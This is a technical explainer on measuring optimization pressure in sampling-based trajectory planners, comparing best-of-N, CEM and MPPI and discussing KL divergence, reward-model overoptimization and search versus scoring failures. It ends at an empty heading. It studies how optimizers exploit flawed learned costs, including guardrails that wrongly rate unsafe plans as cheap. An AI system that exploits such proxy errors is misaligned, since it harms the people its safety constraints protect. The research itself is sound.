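# How to measure optimization pressure in sampling-based trajectory planners

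## Sampling-based planners and the curve to be drawn

A sampling-based trajectory planner chooses actions for a robot or a simulated agent by drawing many candidate action sequences at random, predicting where each would lead, and computing a cost for each predicted outcome. It then acts on the lowest-cost sequence or on an average weighted toward low-cost sequences. The method needs only costs, not gradients, so it can handle tasks such as pushing and walking, where contact makes the cost change abruptly. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's recent spread to parallel computing and better graphics processors.

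In older systems, engineers wrote down both the physics and the cost. Many current planners learn the physics from data and take the cost from a learned representation, so both are wrong in places. A more intensive search still finds plans with a lower computed cost, but past some point those plans may perform worse in the real world. Plotting this effect requires a numerical measure of the planner's optimization pressure, meaning how strongly it has selected plans for low computed cost.

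### World model, cost, plan

A world model is a model trained to predict what an action will do. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains one with two parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent encoding. A predictor takes that encoding and an action and outputs the encoding of the next image. Both parts learn from recorded trajectories that have no rewards or task labels.

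Since the model contains no notion of a task, the user supplies one as a picture of the desired end state. The planner encodes the goal picture as $z_g$, runs the predictor forward through the candidate actions to a final encoding $\hat z_H$, and computes the squared distance between the two:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

A plan here is a sequence of $H$ actions that the planner scores as a single candidate, using the latent cost. Maes and colleagues set $H$ to 5, and each action bundles five consecutive motor commands, so a plan covers 25 time steps. On PushT, a benchmark in which a round pusher has to shove a T-shaped block into a target pose, each command is a pair of coordinates, so a plan is a list of 50 numbers.

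Prediction errors accumulate as the predictor runs on its own output. Planners commonly limit these errors by executing only the first part of a plan, looking at the new image, and planning again, which is called model predictive control. Maes and colleagues, however, execute all five actions before replanning. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how much replanning helps on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a marked spot. With the same model and search budget, a single plan reached the goal in 111 of 144 trials and a replanning agent in 131.

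### Three ways to search

Every sampling-based planner starts from a reference distribution, which is its distribution over plans before it evaluates any costs. In LeWorldModel this is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Planners differ in how they use the samples they draw.

Best-of-N, also known as random shooting, is the simplest:

1. Draw $N$ plans from the reference distribution.
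2. Run each through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Execute the plan with the lowest cost.

Jordana and colleagues describe predictive sampling, a repeated version that draws each new batch of plans around the best plan so far and keeps that plan unless the batch contains a better one.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) also repeats, but it moves a whole distribution. With the settings that Maes and colleagues used on PushT, it runs as follows:

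1. Start with the reference Gaussian as the proposal, the distribution from which the planner draws candidates.
2. Draw 300 plans from the proposal and compute their costs.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest, the elites. The elite fraction is 10%.
4. Refit the proposal, setting its mean and variance to those of the elites.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 30 iterations in all, and output the final mean.

A full run takes 9,000 passes through the world model to produce one plan, though Maes and colleagues stopped at 10 iterations on their other tasks. The agent executes an average of the elites, which the planner never scores, as Zhang and Li point out. This matters for measurement, although in practice the average can perform about as well as a 
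scored candidate. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CEM on 112 short tasks from the robot-arm benchmark Metaworld. The final mean failed 67 of them, and the best-scoring single candidate failed 68.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) throws no candidate away:

1. Draw $K$ plans from a Gaussian centred on the current plan.
2. Compute their costs $c_1, \dots, c_K$.
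3. Give plan $k$ the weight $w_k = e^{-c_k/\lambda} \big/ \sum_j e^{-c_j/\lambda}$, so that the weights sum to one.
4. Replace the current plan with the weighted average of the draws, or move it part of the way there.

The original version of MPPI made one such update per control step, while Jordana and colleagues repeat the update in a loop. The parameter $\lambda$ is the temperature. For three plans with costs 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the weights at $\lambda = 0.1$ are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the third plan hardly counts. At $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, which is close to a plain average. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-cost sample and MPPI becomes best-of-N. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become equal regardless of cost. Jordana and colleagues note that CEM fits the same template, with equal weights on the elites and zero on all other samples.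 The exponential form comes from an information-theoretic derivation that also involves KL divergence, which is one reason to expect KL divergence on the axis.

### Where the predicted cost goes wrong

All three procedures select on predicted cost, the cost the planner computes for an imagined outcome. The user cares about the true cost, which depends on what happens when the agent executes the plan. Differences between the two can arise in two places.

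The predictor is one source of error. On the Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues used the same latent distance as the cost for both the image the simulator reached and the model's prediction of that image. With the simulator's images, a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. With the predictions, the figure was 54%, where chance would give 50%.

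The other is the distance itself. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) mapped the latent cost over a maze, using rendered images and no prediction. Close to the goal, the cost is often a good guide. Farther away, it can be lower at a spot that looks similar but lies across a wall, while the legal route through the doorway first raises the cost. When *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with a perfect simulator on a two-room navigation task, the success rate under plain latent distance fell by 5 to 8 points. That test used 100 start-goal pairs and a single random seed, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but it is hard to attribute failures to prediction error when they remain under exact prediction.

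Errors like these do more harm than they would if the planner chose plans at random, because it picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost and so favors underestimates. Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of exactly 1, and the predicted cost of each is off by an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Averaged over the 300 plans, the predictions are about right. But the lowest predicted cost will be about 0.71, since the lowest of 300 normal draws sits nearly three standard deviations below the mean, and the planner will pick that plan only because of its error. This is called the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name to Smith and Winkler (2006) and gives a short proof from Jensen's inequality that the minimum of an estimated cost is, on average, too low.

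### The curve

The optimizer's curse by itself only makes the chosen plan's true cost higher than predicted. In the example, the agent expected a cost of 0.71 and got 1, but it would have got 1 from any of the plans. If the plans differed in true cost and the errors were still normally distributed with the same variance for every plan, drawing more plans would still lower the true cost on average, but by less than predicted. For the true cost to start rising as the planner draws more plans, some bad plans must have predicted costs that are far too low, and they must be rare enough that a search with few samples usually misses them.

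Here is an invented case with that property. Of every 1,000 plans in the reference distribution, 999 are ordinary: their predicted cost is correct and lies anywhere between 1 and 2 with equal probability. The remaining plan hits a flaw in the model, with a predicted cost of 0.2 and a true cost of 3. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

| N | Predicted cost of the chosen plan | True cost of the chosen plan |
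|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The predicted cost falls throughout the table. The true cost also falls at first, reaches its minimum a little above $N = 20$, and then rises. By 300 draws, it is slightly higher than with no search. Plotting both costs against optimization pressure gives an overoptimization curve, and overoptimization begins where the true cost starts to rise.

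Real planners do not reliably follow this curve. Zhang and Li compared a small CEM search on PushT (5 rounds of 64 plans) with the standard one (30 rounds of 300), and success from a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. Judging from only two points, the whole range between those budgets seems to lie on the part of the curve where more search improves success. They also executed the planner's candidates in the environment. On PointMaze, after the large search, the top-scored plan in the final batch succeeded in 75.7% of trials and a randomly chosen one in 76.9%, so by that point in the search, selecting by score gave no further benefit.

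Jia and colleagues quadrupled the CEM population, using two world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, that share a pretrained image encoder. On 96 PushT episodes, successes went from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, and successes went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. Neither Metaworld change in successes is large enough to mean much. The better evidence is the near-zero correlation, across those tasks, between the change in predicted cost and the change in the cost of the real outcome (−0.10 and −0.02). The curve looks flat here rather than rising.

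The clearest divergences between predicted and actual outcomes come from planners that do not sample. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) tracked predicted and simulated distance to the goal on 50 PointMaze trajectories. The gap between the two kept widening when gradient descent optimized the actions, but there was practically no gap with CEM. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) gave a small learned updater, which also follows gradients, 4, 8 or 12 steps at one decision point. In one PushT scene, four steps found a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and the episode succeeded, while eight or twelve steps lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 and the episode failed. Across all 16 test cases, the number of successes fell from 9 to 8 to 7 as steps increased, but every change happened in that same scene, so the evidence is anecdotal,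 though well documented.

For sampling planners, the upturn in true cost is a possibility to test for, and it probably depends on the task, the model and how far the search goes. It matters for safety because some proposed AI agents would leave their decisions to a planner that minimizes a sum of learned costs, including guardrails such as "keep away from people". Such a planner searches for plans that score well on the guardrails, including unsafe plans to which the guardrails wrongly assign a low cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In its hypothetical example, a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may not have time to stop. A designer who knew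 at what point the true cost starts to rise could cap the search before then, provided the cap is in units that are comparable across planners.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

The table above used $N$ to measure optimization pressure, which works for best-of-N but not for comparisons that include CEM. Thirty CEM rounds of 300 draws use as many passes through the world model as one round of 9,000 draws, but CEM ends up sampling from a small region of a 50-dimensional space that the single round would almost certainly miss. $N$ is an even worse measure for MPPI, because lowering the temperature sharpens the selection without adding draws.

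A natural response is to ignore the planner's settings and measure how far its output has moved from where it started. The standard tool for that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the distribution $q$ of plans that the planner outputs and the reference distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\, \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over draws from $q$. For plans with continuous values, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

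Suppose a plan can only pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the reference distribution gives each side probability 0.5. If the planner goes left 90% of the time after selection, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats. If it always goes left, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which is one bit. If it still goes each way half the time, the divergence is zero, however many plans it scored. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ in the 90:10 case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. The divergence also depends on the reference distribution. If that distribution already favoured the left 90:10, always going left would give a divergence of only 0.11 nats, and always going right would give 2.30 nats.

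Which quantity belongs on the horizontal axis is an open question. Unlike the settings of any one planner, KL divergence has the same unit for best-of-N, CEM and MPPI. It is much less clear whether 2 nats from one planner amounts to the same pressure as 2 nats from another. Some people prefer simpler quantities, such as the number of samples, the elite fraction, the number of iterations, the temperature or the planning horizon, because an engineer can read them straight from a configuration file.

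## What a measure of optimization pressure must do

A planner that searches harder usually runs more computation, moves its plan further from the starting point, lowers the predicted cost, and selects more sharply among candidates. Only the sharper selection is optimization pressure. The other three are unreliable substitutes because, although they usually accompany sharper selection, they can diverge from it even in simple cases.

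### Pressure, computation, displacement, improvement

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines a quantity similar to optimization pressure. It is the logarithm of one over the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the optimizer's result. For a planner, the draw comes from the reference distribution, and a plan does at least as well if its predicted cost is no higher than the chosen plan's. If one reference plan in a thousand has a predicted cost that low, the planner scores ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

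The vocabulary is not settled. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay keeps "power" for this quantity and uses "pressure" for effort, roughly the number of rounds times the resources each one uses. Pressure would then be a measure of computation, which gives odd results for sampling planners. A planner could score 9,000 plans and then execute one at random, using as much computation as a full CEM run without selecting anything. Lowering the temperature in MPPI, on the other hand, makes it more selective with no extra computation.

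Displacement, the distance a plan moves in action space, fails differently because it can stay small even when selection is strong. If the best-scoring plan is at the mean of the reference Gaussian, CEM will shrink its proposal onto that plan and reject nearly everything else, while the mean stays roughly where it was. Displacement also needs a common scale for the coordinates, and a plan that mixes gripper openings in millimetres with joint angles in radians has no obvious one.

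Predicted improvement depends on how much the available plans differ in predicted cost. If predicted costs are spread evenly between 1 and 1.01, picking the best of 9,000 plans lowers the cost by just under 0.005 on average. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, picking the better of two plans lowers it by 0.17 on average, over thirty times as much, with hardly any selection. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes the same point about Yudkowsky's bits, which measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is.

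The distinction matters because the true cost starts to rise when the search reaches rare errors. In the invented case with one flawed plan per thousand, best-of-N picks a flawed plan with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. This probability depends on the number of draws and the rarity of the flaw, not on the units of the cost or the computing time.

### The precedent from language models

Plotting overoptimization against KL divergence comes from work on language models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) states that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". Its example is a procedure that keeps drawing samples until one lands in a target set. The divergence is then the negative log of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. This is Yudkowsky's quantity if the set contains everything at or above a given score.

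The main study followed that year. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined what happens when a language model's answers are selected by their scores from a learned reward model. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

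They then optimized the answers against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, with answers in place of plans. The other, reinforcement learning in the form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model's own weights in many small steps. For both methods they plotted the gold score against

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the language model before optimization and $\pi$ the distribution of answers afterwards. The square root makes $d$ behave like a distance: moving the mean of a Gaussian twice as far quadruples the KL divergence and doubles $d$. Since these are rewards, overoptimization appears as a peak followed by a decline. The curves that fitted were

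$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning, each with its own coefficients. Under these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times its peak KL, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues warn that their reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has better support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then extrapolated well to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

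KL worked well as a measure of optimization pressure within a single method, where language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. It worked badly across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same effect. For best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly, while under PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a set of course slides, puts the gap in KL between the two methods at about a factor of ten.

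Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between algorithms. They argued that a change to the model can raise KL without affecting either score if it is irrelevant to the reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. Both problems apply to planners. A planner can raise KL by changing commands in ways that have no effect on the cost. In the earlier example, always passing the obstacle on the left added only 0.69 nats, but that change may be enough to avoid a collision.

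As an alternative, they considered the proxy score itself, the counterpart of predicted improvement. Plotted against proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n's gold score, and later peaked higher.

But one of their side experiments supports using KL. When they added a KL penalty to the training objective, the resulting models had a higher proxy score at any given KL but the same gold score. In the comments on a forum post about the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, guessed that the penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that "those extra steps do something weird". KL was therefore a better guide to gold score than proxy score was and, if Gao's guess is right, a better guide than the amount of computation. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive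 to training settings. When a reader asked why they had chosen KL at all, Gao answered that it was mostly because earlier work had used it.

### What became of the warning

Most later work still used KL as the common axis. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it to measure the degree of optimization for both best-of-n and PPO, the pair that prompted the warning. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses KL rather than computation as the budget for comparing training on fresh answers with training on a fixed dataset. On all four datasets, training on fresh answers did better at equal KL and reached a higher peak. The higher peak is the safer finding because changing the measure on the horizontal axis would not change a curve's maximum height.

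Their two methods share a loss function and differ only in where the answers come from, so they are more alike than best-of-n and PPO are. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly reports that, for a family of methods that train on fixed data with different losses, the peaks are about equally high and come at about the same KL. KL seems to transfer reasonably well between close variants of one procedure.

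If the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning objective needs about as much KL as best-of-n, then PPO's extra KL probably comes from its route through many small weight updates rather than from the objective. Two theoretical results suggest that it does. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares how often best-of-n's selected answer beats an unselected one with the highest rate any method could reach at the same KL, and finds a gap of less than one percentage point. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n approaches the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL limit. But a measure of optimization pressure has to describe the optimizer that somebody ran, and KL still overstates the pressure from PPO.

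*Optimisation Measures* (2023) describes a correction that Scott Garrabrant suggested. It credits an optimizer only with the smallest KL divergence that would have achieved a result at least as good in expectation, and counts any further movement as "wasted motion". (His version puts the reference distribution first, the reverse of Gao's order.) Changes that are irrelevant to the score therefore don't add to the measure. For a fixed reference distribution and utility function, the measure depends only on the expected score achieved, so it is predicted improvement converted into nats.

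*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives partial reassurance about the small, well-aimed change. It assumes that the true rewards of the possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the starting model is independent of them. Then no method with a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise the expected true reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is two standard deviations for two nats and four for eight. The proof bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, then chooses the $t$ that makes this smallest. The second term comes from the normal distribution, so the bound would fail for heavy-tailed rewards, such as those of a robot with a few rare, catastrophic plans.

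Aouad and colleagues call $K$ optimization pressure without qualification. They also report that one scaling law fits both best-of-n and exponential reweighting of samples, but that law relates the peak gold score to the amount of training data. It does not test whether a nat under one method equals a nat under the other. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) questions KL on different grounds. It replaces KL during training with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so reacts much more strongly to answers that the optimizer has made many times more likely. OpenAI's post had already put the 2022 warning briefly as "not all nats are equal", and nobody in this literature has shown that warning to be wrong.

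### Six tests for an axis

The history and the counterexamples suggest what to ask of a horizontal axis for planners.

1. It reads zero when the planner selects nothing. Settings pass this more easily than measurements do. Suppose CEM kept 30 of its 300 PushT plans at random, ignoring cost. In 50 dimensions the average of those 30 would still lie about 1.3 standard deviations from the reference mean, and the refitted Gaussian would sit about 1.7 nats from the reference distribution, purely from sampling noise. The average would probably also have a different predicted cost from a typical plan, because averaging random motions makes them smaller.

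2. It rises when selection sharpens and all else stays the same. The condition is about selection, and deliberately leaves out improvement. *Optimisation Measures* lists six reasonable-looking requirements, among them that a measure be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average linearly over mixtures of outcomes. The post then proves that only a shifted and rescaled expected utility satisfies them all. Anyone who demands that much has already chosen predicted improvement.

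3. It does not change with the units of cost or action. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats this as a basic condition, since multiplying every utility by ten leaves the preferences as they were. Multiply the latent cost by 100 and CEM picks the same elites. MPPI makes the same choices too if the engineer also multiplies λ by 100, yet an axis showing λ would now read a hundred times higher.

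4. It means the same thing for every planner. This is the test that KL failed in Gao's comparison. It also requires a shared starting point. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. For a planner the code supplies one, but MPPI commonly starts from the previous step's plan, which earlier selection has already shaped.

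5. An engineer can compute it from logs. The best-of-n formula needs only n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, and in one of its examples the real divergence levels off at ln 2 while the formula keeps growing. Continuous actions with no tied costs avoid that problem. Poor records are harder to fix. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) had to plot saved KL values of which some were missing and some negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and the original processing could not be fully reconstructed. Planner logs should therefore keep every candidate's cost and each proposal's mean and covariance.

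6. It predicts where the true cost turns. The prediction has to hold for a given world model and cost, since better proxies turn later. By the rule of Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, so ten times the data would justify about 2.3 more nats. A vague prediction is expensive. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule under more than one definition of optimization pressure. The rule prevented overoptimization every time, but on average gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

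The table applies the first five tests to the candidate axes. It omits the test of predicting the turn, because only experiments can settle it. A dash means the answer does not follow from the definitions alone. "Scored plans" means the answer holds when the planner executes a plan it has scored, rather than an average of plans.

| Axis | Zero without selection | Rises with selection | Independent of units | Same meaning across planners | Computable from logs |
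|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model passes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Number of candidates, as ln N | best-of-N only | best-of-N only | yes | no | yes |
| Elite fraction f, as −ln f | yes | within one round | yes | no | yes |
| Number of iterations | no | – | yes | no | yes |
| Inverse temperature, 1/λ | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Planning horizon | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Distance moved in action space | no | no | no | – | yes |
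| Predicted improvement | scored plans | scored plans | no | – | yes |
| KL divergence from the reference | scored plans | scored plans | yes | – | – |

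## Number of candidates

In best-of-N, the number of candidates, N, determines how strongly the planner selects and can be converted exactly to a KL divergence. Most published planners instead use CEM or MPPI, where a larger N can make selection sharper, make the estimate of the same target distribution more accurate, or both.

### Best-of-N in nats

Let $p(x)$ be the reference density of a plan $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the share of reference plans whose predicted cost is no higher than that of $x$, so that $F = 0.01$ marks the edge of the cheapest 1%. Assume that no two plans tie. Best-of-N returns $x$ if it draws $x$ and the other $N-1$ draws all cost more, which has probability $(1-F(x))^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winning one, so the output density is

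$$q(x) = N\,(1-F(x))^{N-1}\,p(x).$$

Choosing the lowest-cost plan from $N$ draws makes the very lowest-cost plans $N$ times as likely as they are in a single draw. With ten draws, a plan of median cost becomes about fifty times less likely.

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over the planner's outputs, which is $\ln N$ plus $N-1$ times the average of $\ln(1-F)$. For a random reference plan, $1-F$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the chosen plan it is the largest of $N$ such numbers, and the logarithm of that largest number averages $-1/N$. Hence

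$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives 4.71 nats for 300 draws, 6.09 for 1,200 and 8.11 for 9,000. Quadrupling the number of draws adds just under 1.39 nats. In the hypothetical case with one flawed plan per thousand, the true cost began to rise at slightly more than 20 draws, or about 2.1 nats.

The formula does not depend on the dimension of the plan or the shape of the cost. The same is true of Yudkowsky's measure, the log of one over the chance that a random plan does at least as well. For best-of-N, his measure averages $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is 6.28 nats at 300 draws. The gap between the two measures approaches about 1.58 nats as N grows, so switching measures would shift an overoptimization curve sideways and barely change its shape.

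The derivation fails when plans can repeat or tie, which continuous plans such as those on PushT rarely do. For discrete plans the formula is only an upper bound, because a repeated plan counts toward $N$ without giving the planner another option to choose from. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that if no output has a reference probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so the error is small when $N^2\delta$ is far below 1. Once the search almost always finds the single best output, whose reference probability is $\varepsilon$, the error grows roughly as $\ln(N\varepsilon)$.

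That safety condition can be much stricter than necessary. For example, suppose a planner chooses five moves from four options each, with all 1,024 plans equally likely. At 300 draws, $N^2\delta$ is about 88, yet the actual divergence is 4.70 nats and the formula gives 4.71. At 9,000 draws, the formula gives 8.11, but the actual divergence is 6.93, the maximum for any selection among 1,024 equally likely plans. Ties in predicted cost also make the formula overstate the divergence. In the invented case, every flawed plan has a predicted cost of 0.2, so the divergence at 9,000 draws is 6.91 nats, the log of 1,000.

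### The same N in MPPI and CEM

At a fixed temperature, more samples make MPPI's weighted average a more accurate estimate of the same quantity. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-N, a closely related method for language models. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities that follow the same exponential formula as MPPI's weights. As N grows at a fixed temperature, the distribution of its output approaches the tilted distribution, which is the reference density multiplied by $e^{-c/\lambda}$ and normalized.

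If the predicted costs of reference plans are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the tilted distribution lies $s^2/(2\lambda^2)$ nats from the reference distribution. With $\lambda = s$ that is half a nat, which soft best-of-N approaches as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N reaches 8.11 nats with 9,000 draws. If N is too small for the temperature, a single plan carries nearly all the weight, and increasing N adds optimization pressure as it does in ordinary best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues find that the smoothing in soft best-of-N reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

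In CEM, the effect of changing N depends on how the number of elites changes with it. If the elite fraction stays at 10%, each round estimates the mean and variance of the lowest-cost tenth of the proposal. Going from 300 samples with 30 elites to 1,200 with 120 doesn't change the quantities being estimated, but it halves the random error in the mean. In the earlier example of elites chosen at random, that change would cut the KL divergence due to sampling noise from about 1.7 nats to about 0.4. Small elite sets also tend to lose variance by chance over successive rounds. More candidates at a fixed elite fraction can therefore lower the KL divergence.

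If the number of elites $K$ stays fixed instead, more samples also make the selection stricter, because the planner keeps a smaller share of them. The log of $N/K$ measures how strict the selection is in one round.

Published sweeps differ on this point. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, varied the number of CEM samples while keeping 10% as elites, so $\ln(N/K)$ was 2.30 nats per round throughout. In their planner, a diffusion model turns random noise into states the agent could reach soon, and CEM searches over the noise for a chain of subgoals. A second CEM search then finds the motor commands for each subgoal. Success rose with the number of samples. It was also consistently higher when the cost included a penalty on noise values more than two standard deviations from zero, which keeps the search close to its reference distribution.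 The gain from more samples could therefore come from better estimation at unchanged pressure per round, but the sweep can't separate that from the effect of searching more widely.

In the fourfold search mentioned earlier, Jia and colleagues went from 300 samples to 1,200 but kept ten elites in both cases, which raised $\ln(N/K)$ from 3.40 to 4.79 nats per round. Plotting both sweeps against N would compare a more accurate search with a more selective one. The two papers share a default of 300 samples, but Zhou and colleagues keep 30 elites and Jia and colleagues keep ten. MPPI code can also combine the two effects. Jia and colleagues ran an MPPI baseline with both a temperature and a fixed count of 64 elites.

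### Search failures and scoring failures

More candidates help if the planner has been missing good plans that its cost would rank first. They do not help if the cost ranks a bad plan above the good ones. Jia and colleagues devised a cheap test to tell these cases apart. It needs a task with a known solution, which they get by replaying part of a recorded demonstration and using the final image as the goal. When the planner fails, they compute the predicted cost of the known solution and compare it with every candidate the planner evaluated:

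- If the known solution costs less than all of them, it is a search failure. The planner would have chosen the solution over its own candidates had it drawn it.
- If at least one candidate costs no more than the known solution, it is a scoring failure.

Search failures accounted for most failures in two environments and none in two others. On the 96 PushT episodes, they made up 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Wall, a navigation task in which an agent must find the door between two rooms, they made up 19 of 25. On Metaworld, none of the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM were search failures. The same was true of the 15 and 10 failures on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen where the planner used models trained on real-robot data.

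DINO-WM's results on Metaworld are an example of a scoring failure. The known solutions had a median predicted cost of 0.58, while the lowest-cost candidates CEM found had 0.32. The same cost computed on the images the simulator actually reached, which Jia and colleagues call the real-outcome cost, was 0 for the known solutions and 0.63 for CEM's choices.

Jia and colleagues note two limits of these labels. After a search failure, a larger search may still not find the solution, and in a scoring failure, the search may also have missed a different good plan. The type of failure can also change within the same environment. On PushT, 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures were scoring failures at the usual goal distance, compared with 13 of 25 at double the distance. Rounding the predictor's weights to 6 bits, with everything else unchanged, raised the share of scoring failures from 22% to 80%.

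On 28 Metaworld development tasks, Jia and colleagues cut the samples per round from 300 to 60 and then 30, still with ten elites, so $\ln(N/K)$ fell from 3.40 to 1.10 nats. Every failure was still a scoring failure, even in the smallest search, which evaluated only 450 plans. Successes fell from 13 to 9 with DINO-WM and from 11 to 8 with JEPA-WM at both smaller sample sizes. The counts are small, but they suggest that selection can still be useful when every failure is a scoring failure.

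### A bound that grows with the log of N

Jia and colleagues explain the two kinds of failure with a simple error model. Write the predicted cost as the real-outcome cost plus an error, $c = c_{\mathrm{real}} + \epsilon$, and let the planner pick the candidate $\hat a$ with the lowest $c$ among N. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,c_{\mathrm{real}}(\hat a) - \min c_{\mathrm{real}} \le 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan. Their real costs therefore differ by at most the difference in their errors. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and the expected value of each is within $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ of zero.

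The bound is $6.8\sigma$ for 300 candidates, $7.5\sigma$ for 1,200 and $8.5\sigma$ for 9,000. Since $\ln N$ is about one nat more than best-of-N's KL divergence, the bound grows roughly with the square root of KL, the scale on which Gao and colleagues plotted their curves. The bound limits only how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best one available. The best one also improves as N grows, so the chosen candidate does not necessarily get worse as the bound rises.

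The assumptions are strong. The errors must average zero, have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and be independent of the real costs. The candidate set must also not depend on the errors. For overoptimization, the most important assumption is that the errors are independent of the real costs. If that holds and the planner draws its candidates independently, the chosen plan is on average no worse than a random one, because lowering a plan's real cost can only raise its chance of being picked. In the invented case, the chosen plan can be worse than a random one because the model's errors fall on exactly the worst plans.

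CEM also violates the condition on the candidate set, because it draws each new batch around plans with low predicted costs, and some of those costs were low only because of error. Jia and colleagues say that none of the conditions hold for CEM as they ran it. They use the error model to predict that a larger search should lower the real-outcome cost where errors are small, and mostly just the predicted cost where errors are large.

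### Four times as many candidates

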